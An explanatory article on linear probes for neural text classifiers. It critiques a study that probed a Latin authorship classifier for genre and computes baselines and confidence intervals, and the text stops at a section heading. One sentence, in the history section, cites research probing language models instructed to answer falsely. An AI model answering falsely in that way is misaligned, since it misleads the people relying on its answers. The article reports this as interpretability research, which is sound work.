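# Linear probes as a test of what a text classifier represents: detecting genre and sub-corpus

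## Text classifiers, document vectors and linear probes

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a document, such as "spam" or an author's name. Most current text classifiers are neural networks, which turn the text into long lists of numbers and compute the label from them. Nobody designed these numbers, and they mean little to a human reader. A linear probe is a small second classifier that a researcher trains on these numbers to find out whether they are enough to predict some property of the document, usually one other than the label. The network being probed is the main classifier, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the researcher probes it. For example, Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023) probed an authorship classifier for medieval Latin in *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* to see whether they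 could predict a text's genre from the classifier's internal numbers.

### From a document to a label

The main classifier today is usually a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, a list of numbers. In the standard size of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that many classifiers still build on, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in this version of BERT. In each layer, an attention step gives every token a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. A feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. The results accumulate across layers. In models of the GPT-2 and LLaMA type, for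 example, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026, *Why Linear Interpretability Works*).

The model computes one vector per token at every layer, and a document may have hundreds of tokens. The document vector is a single list of numbers computed for the whole text at a given layer. There are three common ways to get it. BERT-style classifiers place an artificial marker before the first word and use the marker's vector. In GPT-style models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so researchers use the vector of the final token, the only one that draws on the whole text. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) used the vector at the full stop that closes each sentence. The third way is to average the vectors of all tokens, as *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues,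 2025) did for passages of text. The "document" is often a passage too. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so a longer text is split into pieces, each with its own vector.

The last step is the output layer. For each possible label k it multiplies the document vector h, number by number, with a list of weights u_k, sums the products and adds a constant:

s_k = u_k·h + c_k

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, p(k | h) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. The output layer is linear because it computes the scores only by multiplying by weights and adding. Some classifiers insert a nonlinear step before it.

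The weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, developers train the network on a very large body of unlabelled text until it predicts withheld words well. BERT predicts words masked out of the middle of a sentence, and GPT-style models predict the next word. In fine-tuning, someone adds an output layer with random weights to the pretrained network and continues training on a much smaller set of labelled documents, perhaps a few thousand passages with their authors' names. Usually all the weights change, in small steps. The document vector of a fine-tuned classifier therefore combines information from pretraining with information from the labels, and the vector alone doesn't show which information came from which.

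### Genre and sub-corpus

A text's genre is the kind of text it is, such as a letter, sermon, literary commentary or news report. According to *ChatGPT* (2023), a study of automatic genre identification, researchers traditionally define genres by the author's purpose and by the text's function and conventional form. Genre is distinct from topic, since two letters can be about different things, and keywords alone are not enough to identify a text's genre.

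Someone has to read texts to label them by genre, but a collection already records each document's sub-corpus, the part of the collection it comes from. Researchers therefore often use the sub-corpus as a stand-in for genre. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), which measures how consistently people write on Reddit, explicitly uses the subreddit (the forum in which a post appears) as a proxy for community, topic and genre. This shows the weakness of such proxies, since a document's sub-corpus tends to determine several of its properties at once.

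Genre matters a great deal when a classifier is trained to identify authors. Stylometry, the study of authorship by measurement, is based on the assumption that small habits of language stay more or less constant across one writer's work and differ between writers. But if a training collection holds only letters by one author and only commentaries by another, a classifier can score perfectly on it just by separating letters from commentaries. It will then attribute a commentary by the letter-writer to the wrong person. Setzu and colleagues have in mind scholars of disputed texts, who would want to check that a system responds to writing style and is not misled by, say, topic.

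Measurements give this worry some support. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) tested authorship verifiers, which decide whether the same person wrote two texts. A verifier built on the language model Gemma and one built on decision trees (XGB) both did substantially worse across genres. Training the Gemma model on a mixture of genres recovered much of the loss, and the resulting model even beat models trained directly on the genre pair in question. With text length and training-set size held equal, cross-genre scores fell for every model, though the study attributes this mainly to the smaller training sets that the equalising required.

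A classifier's scores may drop across genres because it learned genre instead of style, or because people write differently in different settings. *Consistent yet Contextual* supports the second explanation. It found that authors who posted in many subreddits had a less consistent style than authors who kept to a few. It also notes, citing earlier research, that many attribution models wrongly learn links between authors and topics. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone, which is one reason to look inside the classifier as well as at its error rate.

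### Fitting a probe, step by step

The researcher first freezes the main classifier, so that nothing done afterwards can alter it. Next come the texts. Each one goes through the frozen network, and the researcher stores its document vector from a chosen layer. Each vector then gets a property label, for example 1 for a letter and 0 for a commentary. The author labels play no part at this stage. On a portion of these pairs the researcher fits a logistic regression, which predicts the property from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector:

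p(z = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here z is the property, w contains one weight for each number in the vector, and b is a constant. The sigmoid maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, and a score of zero gives 0.5. Finally, the researcher runs the fitted probe on texts that were not used to fit it and counts how often it is right.

Real document vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but the vectors in this example have only two, so that the arithmetic fits in a table. The example uses four texts for training and four for testing, and the probe has weights w = (1, −1) and b = 0.

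| Text | Role | Genre | h | w·h + b | p(letter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | training | letter | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | training | letter | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| C | training | commentary | (0, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| D | training | commentary | (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| E | held out | letter | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| F | held out | commentary | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| G | held out | letter | (1, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
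| H | held out | commentary | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |

Fitting searches for the w and b that give the true genres of the training texts a high probability, as measured by the average of −ln(probability given to the true genre), where lower is better. With all weights at zero, every text gets 0.5 and the average is 0.69. With w = (1, −1) it is 0.15. Doubling the weights would lower it to 0.04, and larger weights would keep lowering it because the four training texts separate perfectly, so the usual software adds a penalty on large weights. On the held-out texts the probe gets E, F and H right and G wrong, an accuracy of 75 per cent. Always answering "letter" would have scored 50 per cent, the base rate. A fair coin would get three or more out of four right in 5 cases out of 16, so four texts are too few to support any conclusion.

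A property is decodable when a probe predicts it from the document vector, on held-out texts, better than a stated baseline. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) fitted a linear probe to predict five categories, such as time and character, from BERT's 768-number vectors. The probe has 768 × 5 weights plus 5 constants, or 3,845 adjustable numbers, and was trained on 3,561 examples. A probe with that many adjustable numbers can fit its training data well whether or not the vectors encode the categories, so only the score on the 1,527 held-out examples is informative.

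### Why probes are kept linear

A deep network attached to the document vector might well score higher, but it could compute much of the genre distinction itself. Alain and Bengio (2016) explain the problem using information theory in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A layer computes its output from the layer before it, so it can lose information about the input but never gain any. If the question were whether information about genre is present at all, the raw text would always be the best place to look, but layers differ in how easily a simple classifier can extract that information. They compare a photograph of a lion with the hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person escape the lion.

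They measured this on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into object categories. A linear probe on the input got 99 per cent of validation images wrong, and the error fell at nearly every step to 31 per cent at the last block. Later layers cannot contain more information about an image than the input does, so the error fell because the categories had become easier to separate with a weighted sum.

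Linear probes also match the main classifier's own output layer, which can use only what a weighted sum can capture. They are easy to fit because the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. In the critical survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reports Hewitt and Liang's finding that nonlinear probes tend to memorise more than linear ones, as judged by control tasks, which are made-up tasks with random but consistent labels.

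Belinkov also reports that Pimentel and colleagues disagree, arguing that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a vector holds. They seem to be right about measuring information, but a linear probe is better suited to testing what a linear output layer could pick up.

However, a low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that the vectors don't represent a property. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear final layer. The network reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20 per cent. The score also depends on how the property is defined. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) cite a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached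 only 62 to 75 per cent, while probes on the same network for whether the stone belonged to the player or the opponent reached 99 per cent.

### What a high score is taken to support

Researchers have read high probe scores as support for three claims, which need different evidence:

1. The property is decodable from the document vector.
2. Training the main classifier put it there.
3. The main classifier uses it.

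If a probe scores well on held-out texts against a sensible baseline, that establishes the first claim for the model, layer and set of texts tested. Lee and colleagues argue that such claims have no definite meaning until someone specifies all three.

Showing that training produced a property requires a comparison, because the property may already have been present from pretraining or from the words of the text. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) point out that when a sentence classifier starts from pretrained word vectors, a probe measures the combined result of the task that produced the vectors and the task the classifier was trained for. The same applies to an authorship classifier fine-tuned from BERT, so a high genre score alone is no reason to attribute the genre information to training on author labels.

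A classifier uses a property if changing that property inside the model or in the text, with all else fixed, changes the classifier's output. A property can be decodable without being used, as the toy vectors show. If the main classifier's output layer computes h₁ + h₂ − 2.5 and names author X whenever the result is positive, text A, at (2, 1), scores 0.5 and is labelled X. Moving A to (1, 2) changes only its position along the probe's direction. The probability of "letter" falls from 0.73 to 0.27, but the author score stays at 0.5, so this classifier does not use genre even though genre is decodable from the vectors. If the output layer instead computes h₁ − 1.5, the same move takes the author score from 0.5 to −0.5 and the label flips. The vectors, the probe and its 75 per cent accuracy are the same in both cases. Further probing could not reveal the difference, because the probe does not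 involve the output layer.

Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method, because once the researcher has the vectors, the calculation makes no further use of the task the main classifier was trained for. Lee and colleagues also distinguish the formation of a representation (from text to vector) from its use (from vector to output), and complain that the literature often conflates the two. Some early work did so openly, and Belinkov cites Hupkes and colleagues, who in 2018 preferred linear probes because a more complex probe might infer features that the network does not actually use. But a linear probe can also do this, as the toy classifiers show, since the second has the same linear probe as the first.

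### How the method developed

Belinkov traces the approach to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" for such a linear classifier comes from Alain and Bengio, who likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their networks classified images, and their probes predicted the same categories the networks were trained on. They noted that one could also fit probes to other labels, which became the usual approach in work on language.

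In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used probes to test whether sentence vectors encode length, word content and word order. A classifier given only averaged word vectors sorted sentences into eight length bands with 45 to 65 per cent accuracy, against 20 per cent for always choosing the most common band. Averaging would seem to remove information about length, and the vectors had not been trained to record it. The result is probably due to the average tending to have a smaller norm when more word vectors go into it. Document vectors made by averaging are open to the same effect, and letters and commentaries may well differ in length, so a probe that separates the two genres could be detecting length.

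*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea into a standard set of ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and a balanced test set. Its main results come from a small nonlinear probe, so they are not strictly comparable with results from linear probes, but one of them bears on the claim about training. The probe identified the tense of the main verb 89.2 per cent of the time from a sentence encoder with random weights and pretrained word vectors, and 90.5 per cent of the time from the same kind of encoder trained on English–German translation. Criticism of this sort led Belinkov's 2021 survey to conclude that probes can support relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted, while claims about whether the model uses the property call for interventions on the model.

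Linear probes have since moved to large language models and are now among the most widely used tools for studying them, according to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which also warns that a model does not necessarily rely on the information a probe can decode from it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed the language model Pythia-6.9B through pretraining and found that a probe could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's own predictions reflected it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) probes a model on the prompt, before it writes any code, to predict whether the code will pass its tests, though prompt length alone already predicts this better than guessing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines probes that predict a model's answer when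 it is instructed to respond falsely, and holds that successful prediction does not establish that the decoded information causes the answer.

Probes have also been used to detect genre. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the vectors of Mistral-7B, a general language model, over passages of text and trained a range of simple classifiers as probes to predict the kind of passage. On 3,914 passages written by a related model, in five categories such as narrative, speech and code, the best probe reached a macro F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of a category's texts that the probe finds with how often it is right when it names that category, and macro F1 averages this over categories. On real web pages in eight categories, the best probe reached 0.71. In both cases the probes did better than the same probes on a copy of the model with random weights. Genre can therefore be highly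 decodable in a network that has not been fine-tuned on genre or author labels, which is a reason for caution in interpreting a probe that finds genre in an authorship classifier.

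## A genre probe on an authorship classifier for medieval Latin

Setzu and colleagues wanted to know which general methods for explaining a classifier's decisions would be useful to philologists, historians and linguists, who are seldom experts in machine learning. They tried three methods on authorship classifiers: ranking text features by weight, probing, and retrieving the training passages most similar to a given text. Genre was one of five properties they probed for. The final version, published in the *Journal on Computing and Cultural Heritage* in June 2024, has the same scores as the November 2023 preprint, with some changes of wording.

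### The corpus

The texts come from an attempt to settle a scholarly dispute over whether Dante Alighieri or a forger wrote the *Epistle to Cangrande*, a Latin letter to the ruler of Verona and Vicenza that introduces the last part of the *Divine Comedy*. The epistle's first 13 paragraphs are a dedication in the manner of a letter, and the other 77 are a commentary on the poem. Because these are different kinds of writing, in *MEDLATINEPI and MEDLATINLIT* Corbara, Moreo and colleagues (2020) built a separate training collection for each.

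MedLatinEpi contains 294 letters with an average length of 378 words. MedLatinLit contains 30 works, mostly commentaries and treatises, with an average length of 39,958 words. Nearly all the texts date from the 13th and 14th centuries, and the compilers chose writers close to Dante in culture and style so that a classifier would have to learn fine distinctions. They also removed titles and page numbers and replaced every "v" with "u", because modern editors differ on which letter to use.

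Corbara and colleagues trained a separate verifier on each collection. The one trained on letters gave the dedication a 37 per cent probability of being Dante's, and the one trained on literary works gave the commentary 2 per cent. Genre could do little to help either verifier, since each compared texts of broadly the same kind.

Setzu and colleagues merged the collections and kept five authors. The table gives each author's total word count, summed from the counts that Corbara and colleagues list for each work.

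| Author | Letters (MedLatinEpi) | Literary works (MedLatinLit) |
|---|---|---|
| Dante Alighieri | 12 letters, 6,061 words | 2 treatises, 30,546 words |
| Giovanni Boccaccio | 24 letters, 25,789 words | 3 works, 249,634 words |
| Pier della Vigna | 146 letters, 65,004 words | none |
| Benvenuto da Imola | none | 3 commentaries, 112,427 words |
| Pietro Alighieri | none | 1 commentary, 186,608 words |

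Only Dante and Boccaccio appear in both sub-corpora, so genre is a clue to authorship in the merged corpus. If a passage there is from a letter, it is not by Benvenuto or Pietro, and if it is from a literary work, it is not by Pier della Vigna. The literary works also make up about six-sevenths of the words, and any score on this task should be judged with that imbalance in mind.

The "literary" label is loose, covering Dante's treatise on government, Boccaccio's lives of famous women and his genealogy of the pagan gods, and two commentaries on the *Divine Comedy*. The letters vary too. One that Pier della Vigna wrote when he was chancellor to the emperor Frederick II narrates an episode of the Crusades, and Setzu and colleagues remark that it resembles a historical chronicle.

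They deleted quotations from other writers and anything not in Latin, so the passages they used may contain fewer words than the table suggests. They joined any sentence with fewer than five distinct words to its neighbour and cut each text into consecutive blocks of ten sentences. They randomly put 90 per cent of the resulting 2,729 passages into a training set and the rest into a test set, with the same mix of classes in both. Passages from one work could therefore fall on both sides of the split, which can raise scores. Corbara and colleagues had avoided this in their experiments by keeping all segments of a document together.

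### The main classifier

The main classifier is RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, pretrained on Latin text. Setzu and colleagues fine-tuned it for five epochs (passes through the training set) to identify which of the five authors wrote a passage. RoBERTa has the same 512-token limit as BERT, so they cut off the end of any longer passage. The passages average at most about 250 words, but its tokenizer often splits a Latin word into several tokens, so some passages probably lost their last sentences.

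On the test set, the network named the right author 97.8 per cent of the time, making six errors in about 273 passages (ten per cent of 2,729). Its macro F1 was lower, at 0.963, which suggests that the errors fell more heavily on authors with few passages. A much simpler linear classifier, a support vector machine using the frequencies of two- and three-character sequences, did slightly better, at 98.9 per cent, or about three errors. Telling these five authors apart does not require a neural network, because the differences between them largely show up in spelling and short letter sequences.

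Genre alone could not have produced these results. A classifier using only genre could do no better than assign every letter to Pier della Vigna and every literary work to Boccaccio, which would be right about 47 per cent of the time by word count. If the network uses genre, it must also use a good deal of other information.

### The probe and its five properties

The probe was a logistic regression. Setzu and colleagues chose it partly because a more complex probe might memorise surface patterns, and partly because, they say, the network's own output layer is equally complex and so could extract nothing more from the vectors. The equivalence may be only approximate, because they took the network from the HuggingFace software library, whose ready-made RoBERTa classifier has a nonlinear step before its output weights. They do not name the layer they probed, but their argument about the output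 layer implies it was the last one, and they specify the final hidden state for their retrieval experiment.

They used only the main classifier's training set, about 2,456 passages, for the probes. They split these at random again, with 90 per cent for fitting each probe and 10 per cent, about 246 passages, for testing it. They chose each probe's settings by three-fold cross-validation, fitting on two-thirds of the probe's training data, checking on the remaining third, and rotating the thirds.

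The probe was not trained on its test passages, but the main classifier had been trained on every one of them five times, with the author's name as the label. Fine-tuning adjusts the network so that the vectors of its training passages lead to the correct author, and it may separate these passages more cleanly than new ones. Since the author often determines the genre in this corpus, this could raise a genre probe's accuracy. Using the 273 passages in the main classifier's own test set would have avoided the problem, because the classifier was not fine-tuned on them.

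A probe needs a label for each passage. Genre was the easiest of the five properties to label because it followed from the sub-corpus. Passages from MedLatinEpi got a 1 and those from MedLatinLit a 0.

For syntax, Setzu and colleagues used an automatic tagger to label each word's part of speech. They then took chains of five or ten consecutive tags, such as "noun, adjective, noun, verb, verb", and picked the five chains that best discriminate between the authors by a chi-squared test. This test measures how far a chain's distribution over the authors departs from what it would be if chain and author were unrelated. A separate probe for each chain predicted whether that chain occurs in the passage.

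They treated rhythm the same way, using a program for scanning Latin to mark each syllable as long or short. The chains this time were ten or fifteen syllables long, and they again kept five.

Word lengths and function words (common words such as "et", "in" and "non") were measured as frequencies rather than as present or absent, so the researchers first grouped the passages to give the probe categories to predict. They computed the share of each passage's words that have one letter, two letters, and so on, and the share made up by each of 80 Latin function words from a fixed list. For each property, they then grouped the passages with k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into k groups so that each item lies close to the average of its group. They tried two to ten groups and chose the number by the elbow method, which looks for the point after which extra groups improve the fit only slightly.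 This gave six groups for both properties, and the probe had to predict which one a passage belonged to.

The word-length version needed a correction because k-means uses straight-line distance, which ignores the order of the lengths. Suppose there are only three possible lengths, and one text uses only short words, one only medium words and one only long words. Their shares are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so every pair of texts is 1.41 apart. Setzu and colleagues therefore used running totals, which turn the shares into (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The short-word text is then closer to the medium one (a distance of 1) than to the long one (1.41), as it should be.

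### Results

| Property | What the probe predicts | Possible answers | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech chains (five probes) | whether the chain occurs | 2 | 0.821 to 0.882 | 0.836 to 0.900 |
| Syllable-length chains (five probes) | whether the chain occurs | 2 | 0.601 to 0.670 | 0.601 to 0.674 |
| Word lengths | group of passages | 6 | 0.487 | 0.486 |
| Function words | group of passages | 6 | 0.617 | 0.617 |
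| Genre | sub-corpus | 2 | 0.979 | 0.979 |

Every probing accuracy in the study matches a whole number of correct answers out of 246, truncated to three decimals. For genre that number is 241, so the probe got five passages wrong.

In every row the reported recall equals the accuracy, which happens when the software averages recall over the classes in proportion to their size. The F1 scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a probe did on the rarer class. A probe for a chain that occurs in few passages could miss most of them and still have a high F1.

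The scores are hard to compare with one another. Setzu and colleagues call the results for word lengths and function words poor or mediocre, and suggest that the network does not appear to encode word lengths because the five authors had similar backgrounds and so similar vocabularies. But how good a score of 48.7 per cent is depends on the sizes of the six groups, which they don't report. It is well above the 17 per cent expected from guessing if the groups are equally large, but no better than always naming the largest group if that group holds half the passages. The grouping also divides what is probably a continuous range, so two nearly identical passages can have different labels and the probe is bound to get some wrong.

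They interpret the syllable results more generously, taking accuracies between 60 and 67 per cent to show that the network has knowledge of syllabic quantity. They call this an interesting discovery because, to their knowledge, nobody had looked for it in a transformer before. But there are only two possible answers, so if a chain occurs in 60 per cent of passages, or is missing from 60 per cent, always giving the same answer is 60 per cent accurate. The lowest of the five scores is 60.1 per cent. Without the base rates, the syllable scores support their claim less well than the word-length scores support the opposite of what they conclude from them.

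The part-of-speech scores are higher, and Setzu and colleagues take this to indicate that the network is likely learning from syntax. But the design could produce high scores in two other ways. The researchers chose the chains that differ most between authors, so a probe could guess fairly well whether a chain is present from vectors that recorded only the author. Long passages are also more likely than short ones to contain any given chain, and document vectors can reveal length, as Adi and colleagues found for averaged word vectors.

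Genre has by far the highest score of the five properties. It is also the only one whose labels come directly from the collection each text belongs to, so they contain no errors from a tagger, scanner or grouping algorithm.

### Two readings of the genre score

Setzu and colleagues conclude from the 97.9 per cent result that the network "indeed encodes the genre of the document into the latent space", meaning its internal vectors. They argue that an authorship classifier should rely on style and should not attribute a text to an author merely because that author often writes in the same genre. They present the probe as a reason to check for this, since it could help warn a scholar that the model may be exploiting domain information, by which they mean genre and topic.

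Elsewhere they go further. Introducing the method, they write that probing lets a user find out whether a feature has been "learned and used by the model". After the part-of-speech results, they write that models "leverage" such chains in their tasks. Summing up all five probes, they say that a scholar could learn from the analysis what the model does and does not leverage, and so be reassured about its attributions. In the preprint, Setzu and colleagues also wrote of features that the model "avoids", a word they dropped in the journal version. This is an improvement, because avoiding a feature would mean that the network had it available and passed it over, which a low probe score can't show. The journal version keeps the claim that probing can reveal use, and the study's second author, Corbara, repeats it in the doctoral thesis *Computational Authorship Analysis* (academic year 2023/2024),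 writing that probing allows a user to understand whether a feature "has been learned and used by the model".

The 97.9 per cent result supports the claim that the sub-corpus can be decoded from this network's document vectors, though how well it does so depends on the baseline. It does not bear on the stronger claim that the network uses genre when it names an author.

A scholar would act differently on the two readings. Suppose a classifier like this one had to attribute the commentary portion of the *Epistle to Cangrande*. In the corpus, Dante's literary Latin consists entirely of treatises, while Benvenuto's and Pietro's consists entirely of commentaries. If the network relies on genre, it is biased toward Benvenuto or Pietro over Dante, whoever wrote the text, and the scholar should discard the result. If genre is merely decodable, the result may be sound. The summary's talk of reassurance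 is also odd, because on the strong reading genre has the highest score of the five properties, and it is the one that Setzu and colleagues think the classifier should not use.

The strong claim is plausible, because genre is informative about authorship in the merged corpus and training on author labels rewards any cue that helps, including cues a philologist would reject. But the vectors could also encode genre for a legitimate reason. Corbara notes earlier findings that a person's writing style changes with the intended recipient, and a letter has a recipient in a way that a treatise does not. If a classifier had learned how Boccaccio writes letters and, separately, how he writes about mythology, its vectors would contain a lot of information about genre, and it would be doing what the scholar wants.

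The study's retrieval experiment provides one other piece of evidence about genre. Setzu and colleagues used versions of the two classifiers that decide whether Dante wrote a passage. They picked a random test passage, Pier della Vigna's letter about the Crusades, and looked for the nearest training passages. The nearest passage not by Dante was a letter by Boccaccio, not one of Pier's own. The nearest passage by Dante was a letter about his exile, although letters make up only about a sixth of his words in the corpus. In the journal version, they compare this result with the genre probe and say that it could likewise serve as a warning.

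This is a single example, and the network was fine-tuned differently from the one probed. The support vector machine, which uses only short character sequences, picked the same two neighbours as the neural network. The likeness between these letters is therefore present in the wording itself and need not come from anything the network learned. Like the probe, the distances leave out the output layer.

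Setzu and colleagues tested whether the support vector machine uses its features to decide whether two passages have the same author. They set the feature weights to zero one at a time, starting with the largest, and measured performance after each removal without retraining. After very few removals the classifier was no better than a trivial one, while removing features in random order did much less damage. They did not run a similar test for genre in the RoBERTa network, so their step from saying the network "encodes" genre to saying it "leverages" genre depends on the probe scores.

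## What 97.9 per cent accuracy shows

Setzu and colleagues give no baseline for the genre probe, so it's hard to know how much of the 97.9 per cent came from the document vectors. Someone who had never seen the vectors could guess a passage's genre fairly well, and the word counts that Corbara and colleagues list can be used to estimate how well. The baselines, intervals and tests below for the Latin probe are calculated from the published figures and appear in neither paper. They use word counts in place of passage counts, because neither paper reports how many passages came from each author and genre.

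### The base rate and the label-only baseline

Of the 676,069 words by the five authors, 579,215 are literary prose and about 96,900 are from letters. Always answering "literary" would therefore be right for 85.7 per cent of the words. This is the base rate, the accuracy reached by always predicting the most common value of the property. The probe's accuracy of 97.9 per cent is about 12 points higher.

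The label-only baseline is the accuracy reached by someone who knows the main classifier's label for a text, in this case the author, and nothing else. The best strategy is to guess whichever genre is commonest for that author:

label-only baseline = Σ_y P(y) · max_z P(z | y)

Here y runs over the labels, P(y) is the share of texts with label y, and P(z | y) is the share of those texts whose property has the value z. The table applies this formula to the probe's test set of about 246 passages, assuming the test set has the same proportions as the word counts.

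| Author | Letters expected | Literary passages expected | Best guess | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dante Alighieri | 2 | 11 | literary | 2 |
| Giovanni Boccaccio | 9 | 91 | literary | 9 |
| Pier della Vigna | 24 | 0 | letter | 0 |
| Benvenuto da Imola | 0 | 41 | literary | 0 |
| Pietro Alighieri | 0 | 68 | literary | 0 |
| All five | 35 | 211 | | 11 |

Guessing genre from the author's name fails only on the letters by Dante and Boccaccio. These come to 31,850 words, or 4.7 per cent, so this label-only baseline is about 95.3 per cent accurate. It beats the base rate only because of Pier della Vigna, the only author for whom the best guess is "letter". The probe got 241 passages right, and the author's name alone would get about 234.

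The true proportions among passages could differ from those among words. Setzu and colleagues deleted quotations, which are probably more common in commentaries than in letters. If they deleted a fifth of the literary words, the base rate would be 82.7 per cent and the label-only baseline 94.3. Each passage is ten sentences, so an author who writes longer sentences in letters produces fewer letter passages per word. If the letters by Dante and Boccaccio made up half as large a share of the passages as they do of the words, the label-only baseline would be 97.6 per cent and the probe would beat it by less than one passage. Both teams have published their data or code, so exact counts should be possible.

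The idea has a precedent in research on gender bias in image classifiers. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to predict whether an image showed a man or a woman from only the correct labels for the objects or actions in it. Its accuracy, which they called dataset leakage, was 67.7 per cent on the image collection COCO and 68.3 per cent on another, imSitu, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They then predicted gender from the outputs of a network trained to produce those labels, and accuracy was 70.5 per cent on COCO and 76.9 per cent on imSitu.

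They also adjusted for the network's mistakes. Random errors make a label less informative about gender, so they corrupted the correct labels until these were only as accurate as the network's. This lowered the comparison figures to 60.5 and 56.5 per cent. The adjustment would be small for the Latin classifier, because it rarely names the wrong author.

Wang and colleagues gave their classifier the network's raw output scores in one case and yes-or-no labels in the other. Scores can contain more information than the labels derived from them, so the comparison is not quite like for like. The Latin network's five author scores could likewise contain more information about genre than the name of the top-scoring author, so 95.3 per cent may understate how accurately genre can be predicted from the network's output.

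### Why author information is enough for a genre probe

A linear probe can predict genre from the document vectors of a classifier trained to separate authors, even if those vectors contain no information about genre beyond what authorship provides. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each vector had only five numbers, one for each author, with a 1 for the true author and 0 for the rest. Boccaccio's letters would then have the same vector as the chapters of his mythology. A probe with a weight of 1 on Pier's number, 0 on the others and a constant of −0.5 would still reach 95.3 per cent accuracy on genre, by giving Pier's documents a score of 0.5 and everyone else's −0.5.

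A linear probe can recover any division of the five authors into two groups from such vectors. For example, a probe for whether the author's first name begins with P would be perfectly accurate, but that would not show that the network had learned about initials. A real network's vectors are messier, but training on author labels pushes them toward this kind of separation.

A probe for genre can rely on authorship even when the vectors contain a genre signal that is enough for perfect accuracy. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that this can happen with classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. Under mild conditions, logistic regression on separable data approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough.

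For example, suppose the first number in a vector describes the author (1 for Pier, −1 for anyone else) and the second describes the genre (1 for a letter, −1 for a literary work). Pier's letters are at (1, 1) and literary works by the others are at (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the genre number has a boundary at distance 1 from both points. A probe that weights the two numbers equally has a boundary at distance √2, about 1.41, so fitting selects it. A letter by Boccaccio, at (−1, 1), scores exactly zero on this probe, although the genre number alone would have identified it. In a real training set, a few letters by Boccaccio would make the probe rely more on the genre number. The proof assumes only that the two signals agree on the examples nearest the boundary.

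Kumar and colleagues also define κ, the share of texts on which label and property agree, for tasks with two labels and two values of the property. They point out that if every feature of the property itself were removed, the features needed for the main task would still predict the property at about this rate. When most texts with each label have the property value that agrees with it, κ equals the label-only baseline.

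*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage in the opposite direction, in networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then compute the label from them. The test uses the concepts least correlated with the label, and compares how well a linear classifier predicts the label from their true values and from the network's predicted values. If the predicted values do better, they contain information about the label that isn't part of the concepts. A similar check would work on the Latin probe. Literary passages all have the same genre, so if the probe's score still distinguished Dante from Pietro among them, the probe would be responding partly to authorship.

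The strength of the relation also depends on the direction of prediction. *DPA* (2024), a later paper on measuring such bias, requires a good metric to identify direction. In the merged Latin corpus, the author predicts the genre 95 per cent of the time, but the genre predicts the author only about 47 per cent of the time. One would therefore expect a high genre score from a good authorship classifier.

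### Sampling error

The 97.9 per cent comes from five errors in about 246 passages, and another random test set would have given a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying accuracy. It suits proportions near 100 per cent better than the textbook formula, which can run past 100. With p the observed accuracy, n the number of passages and q = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its two ends are

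[p + q²/2n ± q·√(p(1 − p)/n + q²/4n²)] / (1 + q²/n)

For 241 correct out of 246, the interval is 95.3 to 99.1 per cent. The base rate of 85.7 per cent is far below it, so the probe clearly does better than always answering "literary". The label-only baseline of 95.3 per cent is at the lower end of the interval.

The interval is also too narrow, because the formula assumes independent passages. The literary passages come from only nine works, and one of them, Boccaccio's genealogy of the gods, makes up 29 per cent of the words in the corpus. Neighbouring passages in a work share subject matter and vocabulary, so a probe that gets one right will probably get the next one right. If the 246 passages were equivalent to only 123 independent ones, the interval would widen to 93.7–99.4 per cent.

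The random split is a separate problem. It usually gives higher scores than a grouped split, which keeps all passages from the same work together, but it can also give lower ones. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe scored 0.244 when a random split separated pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels, and 0.56 when the split kept each pair together.

### Errors on letters

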